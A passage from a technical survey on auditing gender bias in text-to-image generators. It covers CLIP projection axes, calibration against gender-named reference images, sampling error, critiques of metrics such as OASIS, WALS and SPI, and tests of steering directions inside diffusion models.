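After applying any of these controls, the auditor can test the axis on a style that was not used to build it. For example, an axis fitted on photographs should still order paintings by perceived gender. To check this, the auditor generates paintings of women and men and asks people to label the perceived gender in each without seeing the scores. A suitable measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen painting labeled as a woman scores higher than one labeled as a man. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

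An axis can pass this test and still have a style component, because shifting every painting's score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the paintings. The auditor should also compare across styles, checking how often a photographed woman scores above a painted man and how often a painted woman scores above a photographed man. If painterly style pushes scores towards the female end, the first figure will be lower than the second.

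Some paintings are hard to classify by any method. On full-size historical pictures, the StyleGender classifier reached 97% accuracy for Neoclassicism but only 78% for Cubism, so a poor result on Cubist portraits could mean that gender is hard to read in them. On pictures generated from simple prompts, the classifier was at least 98% accurate in every style. This was not a held-out test, because the classifier could compare each picture with others in the same style, but the result shows that the CLIP embeddings of those pictures contain information about gender. If an axis fails on pictures like these, the problem is probably the axis.

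The auditor can repeat the test, holding out a different style each time, but an axis that relies on long hair or smiling could still pass every test.

### Contamination or part of the bias?

Suppose a generator depicts female doctors in soft, painterly portraits and male doctors in sharp photographs. An auditor could treat the difference in style as contamination to remove or as a bias to report.

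The main reason to remove style from the gender axis is that the audit may be about who appears in the images. If the axis gives a painted man a female score, the measured share of women among the doctors will be wrong. Style could also distort comparisons between generators, since one that produces more paintings would seem to produce more women.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with evidence from four collections of real photographs. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture guessed the person's gender correctly in 71 to 81% of cases. Hirota and colleagues then used CLIP to retrieve photographs for neutral prompts and measured the gender imbalance among the results. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one CLIP version by 16.6% on average, and weakly blurring the backgrounds changed it by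 43% in one collection. Changing the lighting, which was only weakly related to gender, usually had little effect. They conclude that such benchmarks measure responses to spurious features instead of gender bias.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The changes show that the measured bias depends on objects and backgrounds, but this dependence can itself be a gender stereotype, for instance if a model associates women with kitchens. The black rectangles also make the photographs unusual, which may affect CLIP in other ways.

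One argument for reporting the style difference is that it affects what viewers see. If a textbook publisher asks for a female engineer and gets a woman posing beside a machine, the count of women is right but the picture still undermines its purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues built their audit for such cases, where counting can reveal no problem. Riccio and colleagues argue that artistic styles have social meanings, so treating style as a neutral filter hides part of what a generator has learned from art history. Hirota and colleagues themselves warn of "overadjustment", in which removing everything correlated with gender also removes informative cues.

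A study can report a difference without calling it harmful. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* measures all significant differences in objects, but suggests that linking women with dresses may be harmless while linking them with kitchens might not be.

The choice depends on the question. An auditor estimating how many women a neutral prompt produces should control for style, while one studying how a generator portrays women should measure it. Projection allows the auditor to report both, because the original score splits exactly into two parts:

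a · x = a′ · x + (a · r)(r · x).

Here a′ is the axis after projection and before rescaling. The first part is the score without the realism direction, and the second is realism's contribution. If doctors and nurses differ mainly in the second part, the auditor should describe the result as a difference in style and note that r may contain some gender information.

To measure the style gap between women and men directly, the auditor can generate pairs of images from the same seed, with prompts that differ only in the gender they name. The average of r · (xʷ − xᵐ) for doctors measures how much more painterly the images of women are than those of men. Subtracting the same average for portraits with no occupation shows how much the occupation adds to that gap. Large gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, so the auditor should also publish the spread across pairs.

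## Turning an axis into an audit score

An auditor can't interpret a raw projection score such as 0.14 without knowing where portraits of men and women fall on the same axis. The auditor can find out by scoring a second group of portraits, made with prompts that name the gender.

### From neutral prompts to calibrated scores

Small changes in the wording of the neutral prompts that start the audit can have large effects. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 images for each of four near-synonyms with two commercial generators. With OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, women made up 0.8% of the pictures for "a human being", 8.0% for "an individual", 36.2% for "a person" and 72.5% for "someone". With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the range was 86.5% to 99.5%. An auditor should therefore choose several wordings before seeing any pictures and report the result for each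 one. For the 200 doctors, this could mean five wordings with 40 portraits each.

The auditor then makes two reference sets with the same generator, settings and wordings, adding "woman" or "man" to each prompt. *Strike a POSE* used 50 reference seeds per gender. Keeping the occupation in the prompts puts white coats and stethoscopes in both sets. If the references showed people without an occupation, any effect of a white coat on the score would look like a difference in gender. The auditor also removes references that don't show the requested gender.

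Each portrait then gets a raw projection score s on the gender axis. If m and f are the average raw scores of the male and female references, the calibrated score is

c = (s − m) / (f − m).

The male references now average 0 and the female references 1, though a single portrait can score below 0 or above 1. Calibration cancels the constant shift caused by the gap between CLIP's text and image embeddings, but it doesn't remove confounds such as painterly style.

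If the axis is image-defined, the auditor should calibrate it on different portraits from those that defined it. The difference between two averages includes some chance differences between the particular portraits, so those portraits look further apart on the axis than new ones would. The gap for new portraits is smaller by a factor of about

‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + 2T/n),

where d is the true difference between the average embeddings of women and men, T is the total variance within each gender and n is the number of portraits per gender. With invented values of ‖d‖² = 0.04, T = 0.3 and n = 50, the factor is 0.77. New portraits of men would then average 0.12 instead of 0, and new portraits of women 0.88 instead of 1. A set with 20% women would average 0.27. Using half of the references to build the axis and the other half to calibrate it avoids this error. A text-defined axis doesn't have the problem.

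*Strike a POSE* also measured a noise floor, the difference that chance alone produces, by comparing independent pictures of the same gender. An auditor can run a similar check by calibrating with some of the male references and scoring the rest. The scores of those remaining references should average close to 0.

### One average, several explanations

Suppose that the male references average 0.10, the female references 0.30 and the 200 doctors 0.14. The calibrated average for the doctors is

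(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.2.

This could mean that one doctor in five is a woman. It could also mean that all 200 are men who look slightly more feminine than the male references. In general, the calibrated average equals

pF + (1 − p)M,

where p is the share of women among the doctors, and F and M are the average scores of those women and men. Many combinations of p, F and M give 0.2. For example, 30% of the doctors could be women who average 1, while the men average −0.14.

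An auditor can distinguish these cases by the distribution of the scores. The table is based on the assumption that scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 0.04 before calibration.

| | 40 women, 160 men | 200 slightly feminine men | 60 women, 140 men with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
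| Portraits above 0.5 | about 41 | about 13 | about 60 |
| Portraits between 0.4 and 0.6 | about 4 | about 27 | about 2 |

The auditor should publish a histogram of the scores alongside the average and have people label the perceived gender of the portraits. Without labels, an auditor who counted every score above 0.5 as a woman would report 13 women in the second case, where the set has none. With labels, the auditor can report p, F and M separately. Unlike a count of women, F and M show whether the women and men look more or less feminine than they do when the prompt names their gender.

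### Sampling error

If 40 of the 200 doctors are women, the counted share is 20% and its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the generator's true share for these prompts could plausibly be from 14.5% to 25.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

For estimating the share of women, a careful count is better than the average projection score, which is less precise. With a standard deviation of 0.45, the average score has a margin of error of 0.062 on the calibrated scale. Uncertainty in the reference averages raises this to about 0.077 with 50 references per gender.

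None of these margins accounts for the choice of prompts. Gupta and Brown give a 95% interval of 75.1% to 78.7% for their overall figure of 76.4% men. That interval isn't centred on the figure, and the interval for 8,000 independent images would be roughly 75.5% to 77.3%. Even the corrected interval applies only to their 20 occupations and five prompt wordings.

They also measured how much the share of men varied between wordings. The average standard deviation across the five wordings rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing. But each wording had only 20 images per occupation. If the images are independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 9 points at the imbalances they report. So the result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is barely above noise, though Stable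 Diffusion 3 Medium probably does respond to wording. Balestri used 400 images per wording and found differences far too large to be due to chance.

### OASIS and the excess over real-world shares

Dehdashtian and colleagues built OASIS, a set of tools for measuring stereotypes in generated images. They define a stereotype as an attribute that appears more often in the pictures than in reality. For an attribute A, such as being a man, and a concept C, such as doctors, a set of pictures D contains the stereotype if

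max(0, P(A | D, C) − P*(A | C)) ≥ ζ.

Here P is the attribute's share in the pictures, P* is its real-world share and ζ is a tolerance. The left-hand side is the stereotype score. If 60% of real doctors are men, a set of doctor pictures with 75% men scores 15 points and one with 30% men scores 0. Dehdashtian and colleagues would call the second set biased but not stereotyped, because the usual stereotype is that doctors are men.

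They argue that equal shares would be an absurd standard for many attributes. By their figures, 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans, but under this standard a generator would count as unbiased only if it put turbans on half the Iranians it depicted.

To apply the definition, they generated 2,000 images for each nationality with each of three generators. A language model proposed stereotypes and wrote two descriptions for each attribute, one of its presence and one of its absence. CLIP then assigned each image to the closer description. The table gives the share of men for three nationalities, with the stereotype score in brackets.

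| Nationality in the prompt | Real-world share of men | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian | 50% | 98.0% (48.0) | 99.8% (49.8) | 83.6% (33.6) |
| Indian | 51% | 78.5% (27.5) | 78.1% (27.1) | 31.6% (0) |
| Mexican | 48% | 95.1% (47.1) | 85.0% (37.0) | 50.1% (2.1) |

FLUX.1's images of Indians score 0 even though they show twice as many women as men. To detect skews in both directions, an auditor has to test "woman" as a separate attribute, which would score 19.4 here.

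The paper's formula for P multiplies the probabilities for individual images instead of averaging them. With yes-or-no labels, a set that includes both men and women makes the products for "man" and "woman" both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The published percentages can't come from that formula and are presumably the share of images with each label, which an auditor should use too.

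The scores also depend on the accuracy of the real-world figures. Dehdashtian and colleagues assumed 50% wherever they had no statistics, including for the share of Mexicans who wear sombreros. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore scored 0, although 17.6% of the Mexicans in its images wore one. With a more realistic baseline, it would have had a clear excess. The baselines for gender are much more reliable.

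They report higher scores for nationalities with fewer internet users, but this comparison covers only three countries, each with its own list of attributes.

They also asked for doctors, with and without a nationality. The next table shows the percentage of men.

| Generator | Doctor | Indian doctor | Iranian doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78 | 98 | 100 |
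| FLUX.1 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

The figures for "doctor" come from 100 images per generator, not 2,000. If the other prompts had samples of the same size, the rise from 93% to 97% for Stable Diffusion 2 could easily be chance, but the rise for Stable Diffusion 3 could not. Men appeared in 78% of its images of doctors and 78% of its images of Indians, but in 98% of its images of Indian doctors. An auditor could not have predicted this from either prompt alone. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the developers balanced the training data for "doctor" and could not do so for every combination.

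### Does WALS measure variety?

Dehdashtian and colleagues designed the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS) to detect repetitive images, which the stereotype score misses. WALS is the average of the dot products between a text-defined axis δ and the singular vectors of the image embeddings, weighted by the singular values. They interpret a higher value as more variety along the attribute. However, the signs of the singular vectors are arbitrary, and they affect the score. Suppose two singular vectors have singular values of 3 and 1, and their dot products with δ are 0.6 and 0.8. WALS is then (1.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.65. Reversing the second vector describes the same images equally well but changes the score to (1.8 − 0.8)/4 = 0.25. Reversing only the first gives −0.25, and reversing both gives −0.65. Using the absolute value of each dot product gives 0.65 in every case.

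The paper doesn't mention centring the embeddings, which matters just as much. Suppose a generator draws exactly the same doctor 200 times. The images have no variety at all, but without centring their embeddings still have one singular vector, which points along the average embedding μ. WALS is then

±(δ · μ) / ‖μ‖,

which is usually not zero. In more varied sets, the average embedding can still dominate the calculation. For embeddings of length one, the squared length of the average and the total variance add up to 1. With a total variance of 0.3, as in the calibration example, the average accounts for the other 0.7.

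Even with the signs corrected and the data centred, WALS is unsuitable for detecting repetition because it divides by the total over all directions. The gender axis's share of the variance, which uses squares instead, illustrates the problem. The earlier invented example has reference means 0.2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.04 within each gender along the axis and a total within-gender variance of 0.3. In a varied set with equal numbers of women and men, the gender axis accounts for 0.0116 of a total variance of 0.31, or 3.7%. If the generator repeats one typical woman and one typical man, the axis accounts for about 0.01 of a total of 0.16, or about 6%. The repetitive set scores higher because repetition removes a larger share of the variance from the other directions than from the gender axis.

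The length of δ also affects WALS, because the formula doesn't rescale it. A pair of descriptions that CLIP places far apart gives a higher score than a pair it places close together, even when the images vary equally along both directions.

Dehdashtian and colleagues used WALS to compare generators and attributes. They report that FLUX.1 varied hats and turbans more than beards and moustaches, that Stable Diffusion 2 did the reverse, and that Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have low variety for every nationality. They conclude that some generators reduced stereotypes at the expense of variety. WALS is weak evidence for this unless their software handled signs and centring in a way the paper doesn't describe. An auditor looking for repeated faces should instead report the total variance within each gender, across all directions. In the example, this variance is 0.3 for the varied set and 0 for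 the repetitive one.

### Following an attribute through generation

OASIS also includes the Stereotype Propagation Index (SPI), which tracks an attribute while the generator is still working. At each step, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 compute a velocity, the direction in which to change the unfinished picture. Dehdashtian and colleagues computed three velocities from the same unfinished picture: v for the original prompt, v⁺ for a description with the attribute and v⁻ for a description without it. SPI is the cosine similarity

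cos(v, v⁺ − v⁻).

The researchers interpret a positive value as the generator adding the attribute at that step and a negative value as removing it. In one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian person, age and beard formed within the first three steps and gender at the seventh, with little change after the twentieth. Most of the published curves each track a single picture, and the only averaged curve covers 100 pictures of Iranians from Stable Diffusion 3.

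The researchers also estimated the finished picture from the first velocity alone. In three examples for "Iranian person", the estimate showed a turban and a beard, even when the final picture had neither. Later steps can therefore remove features that appear in the first estimate.

Like a raw projection score, SPI doesn't have a reliable zero. If v lies exactly halfway between v⁺ and v⁻, its dot product with v⁺ − v⁻ is

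(‖v⁺‖² − ‖v⁻‖²) / 2,

which is zero only if v⁺ and v⁻ have the same length. A generator that leans towards neither gender could therefore have a positive SPI for "man". The calibration used for portraits solves this problem too:

(v − v⁻) · (v⁺ − v⁻) / ‖v⁺ − v⁻‖².

This is 0 when v equals v⁻, 1 when it equals v⁺ and 0.5 halfway between them.

The last OASIS tool, StOP, searches for phrases that match a cluster of similar pictures. For the Iranian portraits, the phrases included "Imam" and "Sheikh". Dehdashtian and colleagues describe these phrases as associations inside the generator, and prompts containing them did produce similar pictures. But CLIP's scores guided the search, so the phrases may partly reflect CLIP's own associations.

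### Clusters and counts

Some audits compare portraits without projecting them onto an axis. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used clusters to study Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. They wrote 68 prompts that combined words for ethnicity and gender, including "non-binary person", and generated ten pictures per prompt with each system. They sorted the embeddings of these 2,040 pictures into 24 clusters. They also generated pictures for 146 professions and measured which clusters those pictures fell into more or less often.

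The pictures made from the 68 prompts serve the same purpose as gender-named references, but they cover gender and ethnicity together and don't place everyone on a line between "man" and "woman". Luccioni and colleagues took the embeddings from BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, rather than from CLIP, because the question could direct the embedding towards the person. The drawback of using 24 clusters for 68 prompts is that a cluster can contain pictures from prompts for several genders and ethnicities, so the share of doctors who fall in it doesn't measure the share who are women.

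Gender alone was measured by counting words in automatically written captions. Among captions with a gendered word, 38.0% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0% for DALL·E 2. Women made up 47.0% of the US workforce in the same professions. A second model, which briefly described each person's appearance, used a gendered word for less than half of the pictures, but the average share of women was almost the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on one captioning model, though both models could make the same errors.

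In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted women and men on a much larger scale. Their 3,217 neutral prompts covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. For each prompt, they generated 200 images with each of five generators, using five openings such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague".

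One program found the people in each picture and cropped the image around them. A second model, InternVL2-8B, then labelled each person as female, male or unclear. Cropping reduces the background's influence on the label, whereas a CLIP embedding of the whole picture includes the background. InternVL2-8B labelled 228 of 229 people correctly in a human-labelled set of images.

The researchers removed pictures without people, pictures where nobody's gender was clear and pictures showing both women and men. This left 2,293,295 of the original 3,217,000. They dropped a prompt for a generator if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. For the rest, they computed

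female ratio = women's images / (women's images + men's images).

The ratio is easy to understand, but it excludes 302,829 pictures in which nobody had a clear gender. A projection score would place these ambiguous pictures near the middle. In a sample of them, the figures were usually covered, blurred or very small. If a generator hides the faces of one gender more often, for example behind surgical masks, removing those pictures biases the ratio.

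Occupations produced the most extreme results. Women appeared in about 96% of the pictures for nursing jobs, 1% for construction jobs and almost none for installers. The ratios for objects were less extreme, with a peak at around 40% women. Activities averaged 88% women for baby care and 2% for football. An audit of occupations alone would therefore overstate the general gender imbalance in a generator's pictures of people.

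Girrbach and colleagues could compare 365 occupations with US workforce data. FLUX.1 exaggerated the majority in 86% of the occupations where most workers are men and in 61% of those where most are women. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the figures were 82% and 41%, so it more often reduced or reversed a female majority than exaggerated it. These percentages include differences of any size, some of them within sampling error, but the excess of men is too consistent to be chance.

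### Audits from 2026

Several audits published in 2026 measured the share of women in images that widely used generators produced from neutral prompts. The audits used different prompts and methods, so the rows in the table are not a ranking.

| Generator | Prompts | Images | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | "a person" and three near-synonyms | 1,600 | 93.7% | Balestri |
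| GPT Image 1.5 | "a person" and three near-synonyms | 1,600 | 29.4% | Balestri |
| Midjourney 6.1 | portrait of "a person" | 64 | 84.4% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| DALL·E 3 | portrait of "a person" | 64 | 48.4% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | portrait of "a person" | 64 | 87.5% | Weinmann and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 20 occupations | 2,000 | 19.0% | Gupta and Brown |
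| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 20 occupations | 2,000 | 29.9% | Gupta and Brown |

Balestri tested the versions available in late January 2026. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated images in spring 2025 and labelled them by hand. They expected more men than women for "person" and found the opposite overall. One explanation they suggest is that developers had already tried to correct an earlier bias towards men.

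When the prompt changed from "a person" to "a competent person", the share of women fell to 42.2% in Midjourney and 28.1% in DALL·E 3, and Stable Diffusion XL drew no women in 64 pictures. "A warm person" gave almost the same results as "a person". A generator's gender balance for a plain prompt therefore doesn't show what its balance will be when the prompt mentions ability or work. The two rows for Stable Diffusion XL show this too, with 87.5% women for "a person" and 19% across the occupations, although the two studies also differed in settings and labelling.

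Gupta and Brown found improvement in the newest of the four Stable Diffusion versions they tested. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. For the ten occupations they class as historically female, the share of men fell from 65.5% in XL to 45.2% in 3 Medium.

They also report 68.5% men for GPT-image-1 on five occupations, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions. This comparison is weak because it includes only 100 GPT-image-1 pictures, which could not produce exactly 68.5%. The researchers also chose the five occupations on which the Stable Diffusion versions had been most stereotyped, so any other generator was likely to look better.

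Summary scores need checking too. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, tested eight older open generators and concluded that most were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. Their score for neutral prompts is (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the shares in the pictures and the target shares. If the target is 60% men and 40% women, an all-male set scores

(1 + 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.4²)) / 2 = 0.92.

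A generator that never draws a woman can get a seemingly good score of 92 out of 100. The published overall scores, which also cover race and age, range from 82 to 89. The raw shares are more informative. For the prompt "an attractive person", women made up 65% to 90% of the pictures from the five generators for which Luo and colleagues list figures.

An automated score can also become less accurate as generators change. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) compared the attractiveness of generated faces with that of real people in photographs. Generated faces scored higher, and automated measures showed the gap shrinking from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney. In human ratings, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that measures trained on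 real photographs may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing. Attractiveness is harder to measure than perceived gender, but an auditor tracking a generator over time should still make new reference sets and collect new human labels for each version.

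## Testing a direction inside the image generator

The gender axis used to audit the 200 doctors lies in the space of CLIP's image encoder, which processes each portrait only after the generator has finished it. The generator may have no matching direction, or it may have one that doesn't affect the person it draws. For example, earlier layers could determine that the person has long hair, and a late layer could merely represent that fact. The late layer's activations would predict perceived gender well, but changing them wouldn't change the gender of the person in the picture.

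Steering tests whether a direction has an effect. If h is the vector of activations at some layer and v is a direction, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

during generation, where α is the strength, and keeps the prompt and the starting noise the same. For the doctors, an auditor would generate the same 200 portraits with no steering and at several rising strengths, and have people label the perceived gender in each version. They should also record age, pose, clothing, background and style. If the men turn into women and little else changes, the generator responds to v as a gender direction. If the portraits also become painterly, v probably contains some style. Negative strengths test the other end of the direction, and random directions of the same length show how much any disturbance would change the pictures.

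Successful steering doesn't prove that the generator relies on v when the prompt is neutral. Adding a direction computed from the word "woman" may have the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. A stricter test moves every portrait's activations to the midpoint between women and men along v. If the bias depends on v, men should then make up a smaller majority of the portraits.

### SCALEX and the middle of the U-Net

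Haas and colleagues used principal components to find directions in h-space and had to name them afterwards. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) starts from prompts, so every vector already has a description.

The researchers want one vector per prompt rather than one per denoising step, so they add LCM-LoRA, a small set of extra weights that lets the generator predict the finished picture from any noise level in one step. They record the middle layer during the first prediction and skip the later refinements. For each prompt, this gives 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and takes about 1.1 seconds.

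They used ten scenes for each of ten professions, such as "A doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room", and made a female and a male version of each. The score is a difference of distances:

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀).

Here h₀, h_f and h_m are the vectors for the neutral, female and male prompts, and d is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). A positive Δ means the neutral vector is closer to the male vector than to the female one.

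To check whether wording matters, the researchers replaced "female" and "male" with five other pairs and correlated the resulting scores with the original ones.

| Replacement | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" and "man" | 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
| "who is a woman" and "who is a man" | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| First names, such as Sarah and John | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| "she" and "he" | 0.84 | at least 0.96 |
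| "Ms." and "Mr." | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The scores are fairly stable in the older model and less stable in the newer one. If each correlation compares ten professions, these figures are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.91.

The researchers then used CLIP to label the gender of the people in pictures made from the neutral prompts. CLIP's labels matched human labels on 96% of 1,800 images from their experiments. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Δ was about zero for teachers, and 58% of the teachers pictured looked like women. For pilots, Δ was 0.047, and fewer than 2% looked like women. Across the ten professions, the rank correlation between Δ and the share of women, calculated from the published figures, is −0.83 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.78 for Stable Diffusion XL.

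Δ therefore ranks professions reasonably well, but it doesn't measure the share of women. Doctors had a higher Δ than chefs (0.017 against 0.014), yet 45% of the doctors looked like women, compared with only 12% of the chefs. Also, four of the 100 prompts aren't gender-neutral because they contain "his" or "her", including "A teacher organizing a field trip with her students outside".

The evidence so far is correlational. To test causation, Zeng, Chen and Wong subtracted the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the vector for "a portrait of a woman" and added the result while the generator drew a king, a farmer and a scientist, which turned the men into women. Such vectors also worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the extra weights. But the evidence from this test consists of a few example pictures, with no counts and no series of strengths, so it shows that the direction can change gender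 but not how reliably it does so or what else it changes.

### Gender that the prompt leaves open

SCALEX computes its directions from prompts that name a gender, while the bias appears when the prompt names none. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) examined whether the two cases differ inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them with a classifier, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. They used the linear classifier's weights as the steering direction.

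They compared cross-attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the picture, with self-attention layers, which exchange information between parts of the picture. Gender was easier to read after self-attention, especially near the middle of the network.

The steering test pushed each batch of pictures towards women or men at random, so a balanced result required the direction to work both ways. The researchers measured the distance between the generated shares and equal shares, which for two genders is √2 × |p − ½|, where p is the share of women. This distance fell from 0.564 without steering (a 90–10 split) to 0.365 with steering after cross-attention (76–24) and 0.085 with steering after self-attention (56–44). Image quality was almost the same in both steered sets. Testing several values of α would make the comparison stronger, because the same α can make a large change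 in one layer and a small one in another.

Another classifier used only the activations to distinguish pictures of men made with the prompt "a photo of a person" from those made with "a photo of a man". It was right 62% of the time, and 71% for the corresponding pictures of women, where chance is 50%. Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the generator uses a different mechanism for gender when the prompt doesn't specify it than when it does. The steering results suggest that this difference matters little for control. Directions from neutral and gender-named prompts left almost the same imbalance (0.089 and 0.087), although the neutral ones preserved more of the original picture. This gives auditors some reassurance that references with a named gender can supply a usable direction.

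The researchers also steered pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama in Stable Diffusion XL. Steering the 20 layers with the most accurate classifiers produced Obama in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. They don't report how often Obama appeared without steering, and he was already one of the three presidents the generator typically drew, so the effect of steering random layers is unknown. A steering test of gender also needs to measure how often each gender appears without steering.

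Researchers can also test a direction without altering any activations. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, trained linear gender classifiers on the middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model then wrote prompts without obvious references to gender, and the classifier's output helped choose each next word. Men appeared in 69% of the pictures when the language model wrote alone and in 91% when the classifier guided it towards men. Guidance towards women raised women's share from 27% to 66%. The researchers discarded the 16 to 17% of strongly guided prompts that revealed the gender.

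The classifier's direction therefore predicts what the generator will draw for new prompts. This doesn't show that the direction causes the result, since the guided prompts also change the activity and the setting. The advantage of this test is that it uses activations the generator produces normally, whereas strong steering can push the generator into states that no prompt would cause.

### Adding a gender vector to the text embedding

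An experimenter can also intervene earlier, in the embedding that the text encoder passes to the generator. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, did this with FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They computed a vector for each attribute by averaging over ten professions:

v_A = (1/10) Σₖ [E(profession k with attribute A) − E(profession k)],

where E is the CLIP text embedding of the whole prompt. They scaled each vector to length one and added it to the embedding of a neutral prompt.

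The vectors for "male" and "female" had a positive cosine similarity. Both measure the change from a prompt that names no gender, so both include the effect of naming any gender. If s is that shared effect and g is half the difference between the two vectors, the unscaled vectors are roughly s + g for "female" and s − g for "male". Subtracting the "male" vector from the "female" vector leaves 2g, the text-defined axis from earlier. Steering with the "female" vector alone also adds s.

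To test what they call local linearity, Sambandham and Schön raised the strength from 0 to 5 for two professions not used to compute the vectors. The perceived gender of carpenters changed from male to female at a strength of about 0.75, and that of nurses from female to male at about 1.5. They measured coherence by asking three visual question-answering models whether the person was a carpenter or a nurse and averaging the probability of "yes". Coherence remained stable while the gender changed and fell sharply above a strength of about 3.

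The gender classifier's confidence kept rising or falling as α increased, which the researchers take as evidence that the space is locally linear. Linearity is a stronger property, though, because it would require equal steps in α to produce equal changes. Over a range of strengths, the vector changes gender while the profession remains recognisable. The coherence score wouldn't detect a change in age, pose or style, so the experiment doesn't establish that only gender changes.

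It took twice the strength to change the gender of the nurses as to change that of the carpenters. This doesn't necessarily mean that FLUX.1 associates nurses with women twice as strongly as it associates carpenters with men, because the nurses received the "male" vector and the carpenters the "female" one, and a unit of one may not have the same effect as a unit of the other. Comparing professions that start with the same majority gender, using the same vector, would avoid this problem.

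Next, the researchers fixed the strength at 1.25, used both vectors and generated 100 pictures for each of four professions. Three were new, but "mechanic" was one of the ten they had used to compute the vectors. They report entropy, which is 0 if everyone has the same gender and 1 for an even split. On FLUX.1, entropy rose from 0.08 to 1.00 for mechanics and from 0.00 to 0.95 for nurses. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it reached only 0.39 for flight attendants, a split of about 92 to 8, so a fixed strength is not enough for every profession.

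Averaging the gender vector over professions mattered, because with a vector taken only from "mechanic", 96% of the carpenters remained men. Sambandham and Schön attribute such failures to the source profession's bias, which a difference taken from one profession doesn't cancel.

### Sparse features in the text encoder

*Embedding Arithmetic* subtracts whole embeddings, while *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* first breaks them into features using a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at once, and then reconstructs the original vector from them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the list was 32 times as long as the CLIP text encoder's vector, and training allowed 32 active features.

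The researchers trained it on 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average features of the women's biographies from the average features of the men's biographies. For a job outside the list, they combined the stored differences, giving more weight to those most similar to the job's own features. The decoder W turned the result back into an ordinary vector, and they subtracted a small multiple of that vector at the word for the job.

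Because the decoder is linear, the sparse features may contribute less than the description suggests. If μ_m and μ_f are the average features and b is the decoder's constant term, then

W(μ_m − μ_f) = (Wμ_m + b) − (Wμ_f + b).

The right-hand side is the difference between the average reconstructed embeddings of the men's and women's biographies. If the autoencoder is accurate, this is almost the same as the difference between the average original embeddings for the occupation. The paper doesn't compare the two, so the benefit of the sparse features remains unknown. The features would matter more if the researchers kept only those that clearly represent gender.

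The paper measures the share of the more common gender in ten pictures for each of 83 jobs, then averages over the jobs. A fair generator would score about 62% rather than 50%, because ten random pictures rarely split evenly. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the figure fell modestly, from 85.18% to 83.49%. The drop amounts to 14 pictures out of 830, which could easily be due to chance if the two sets of pictures are independent.

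On Stable Diffusion XL, the figure fell by more than 6 points, but the Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied the pictures are, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. The paper still calls image quality comparable before and after. Another problem is that the formula subtracts a male-minus-female difference for every job, so it should push nurses further towards women, even if nearly all the pictured nurses are women.

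### Generators without a U-Net

These methods depend on different parts of the generator, so some of them carry over to newer systems and others don't.

| Method | Where it reads or adds the direction | Needs a U-Net? | Needs a CLIP text encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALEX | h-space | Yes | No, but both tested models have one |
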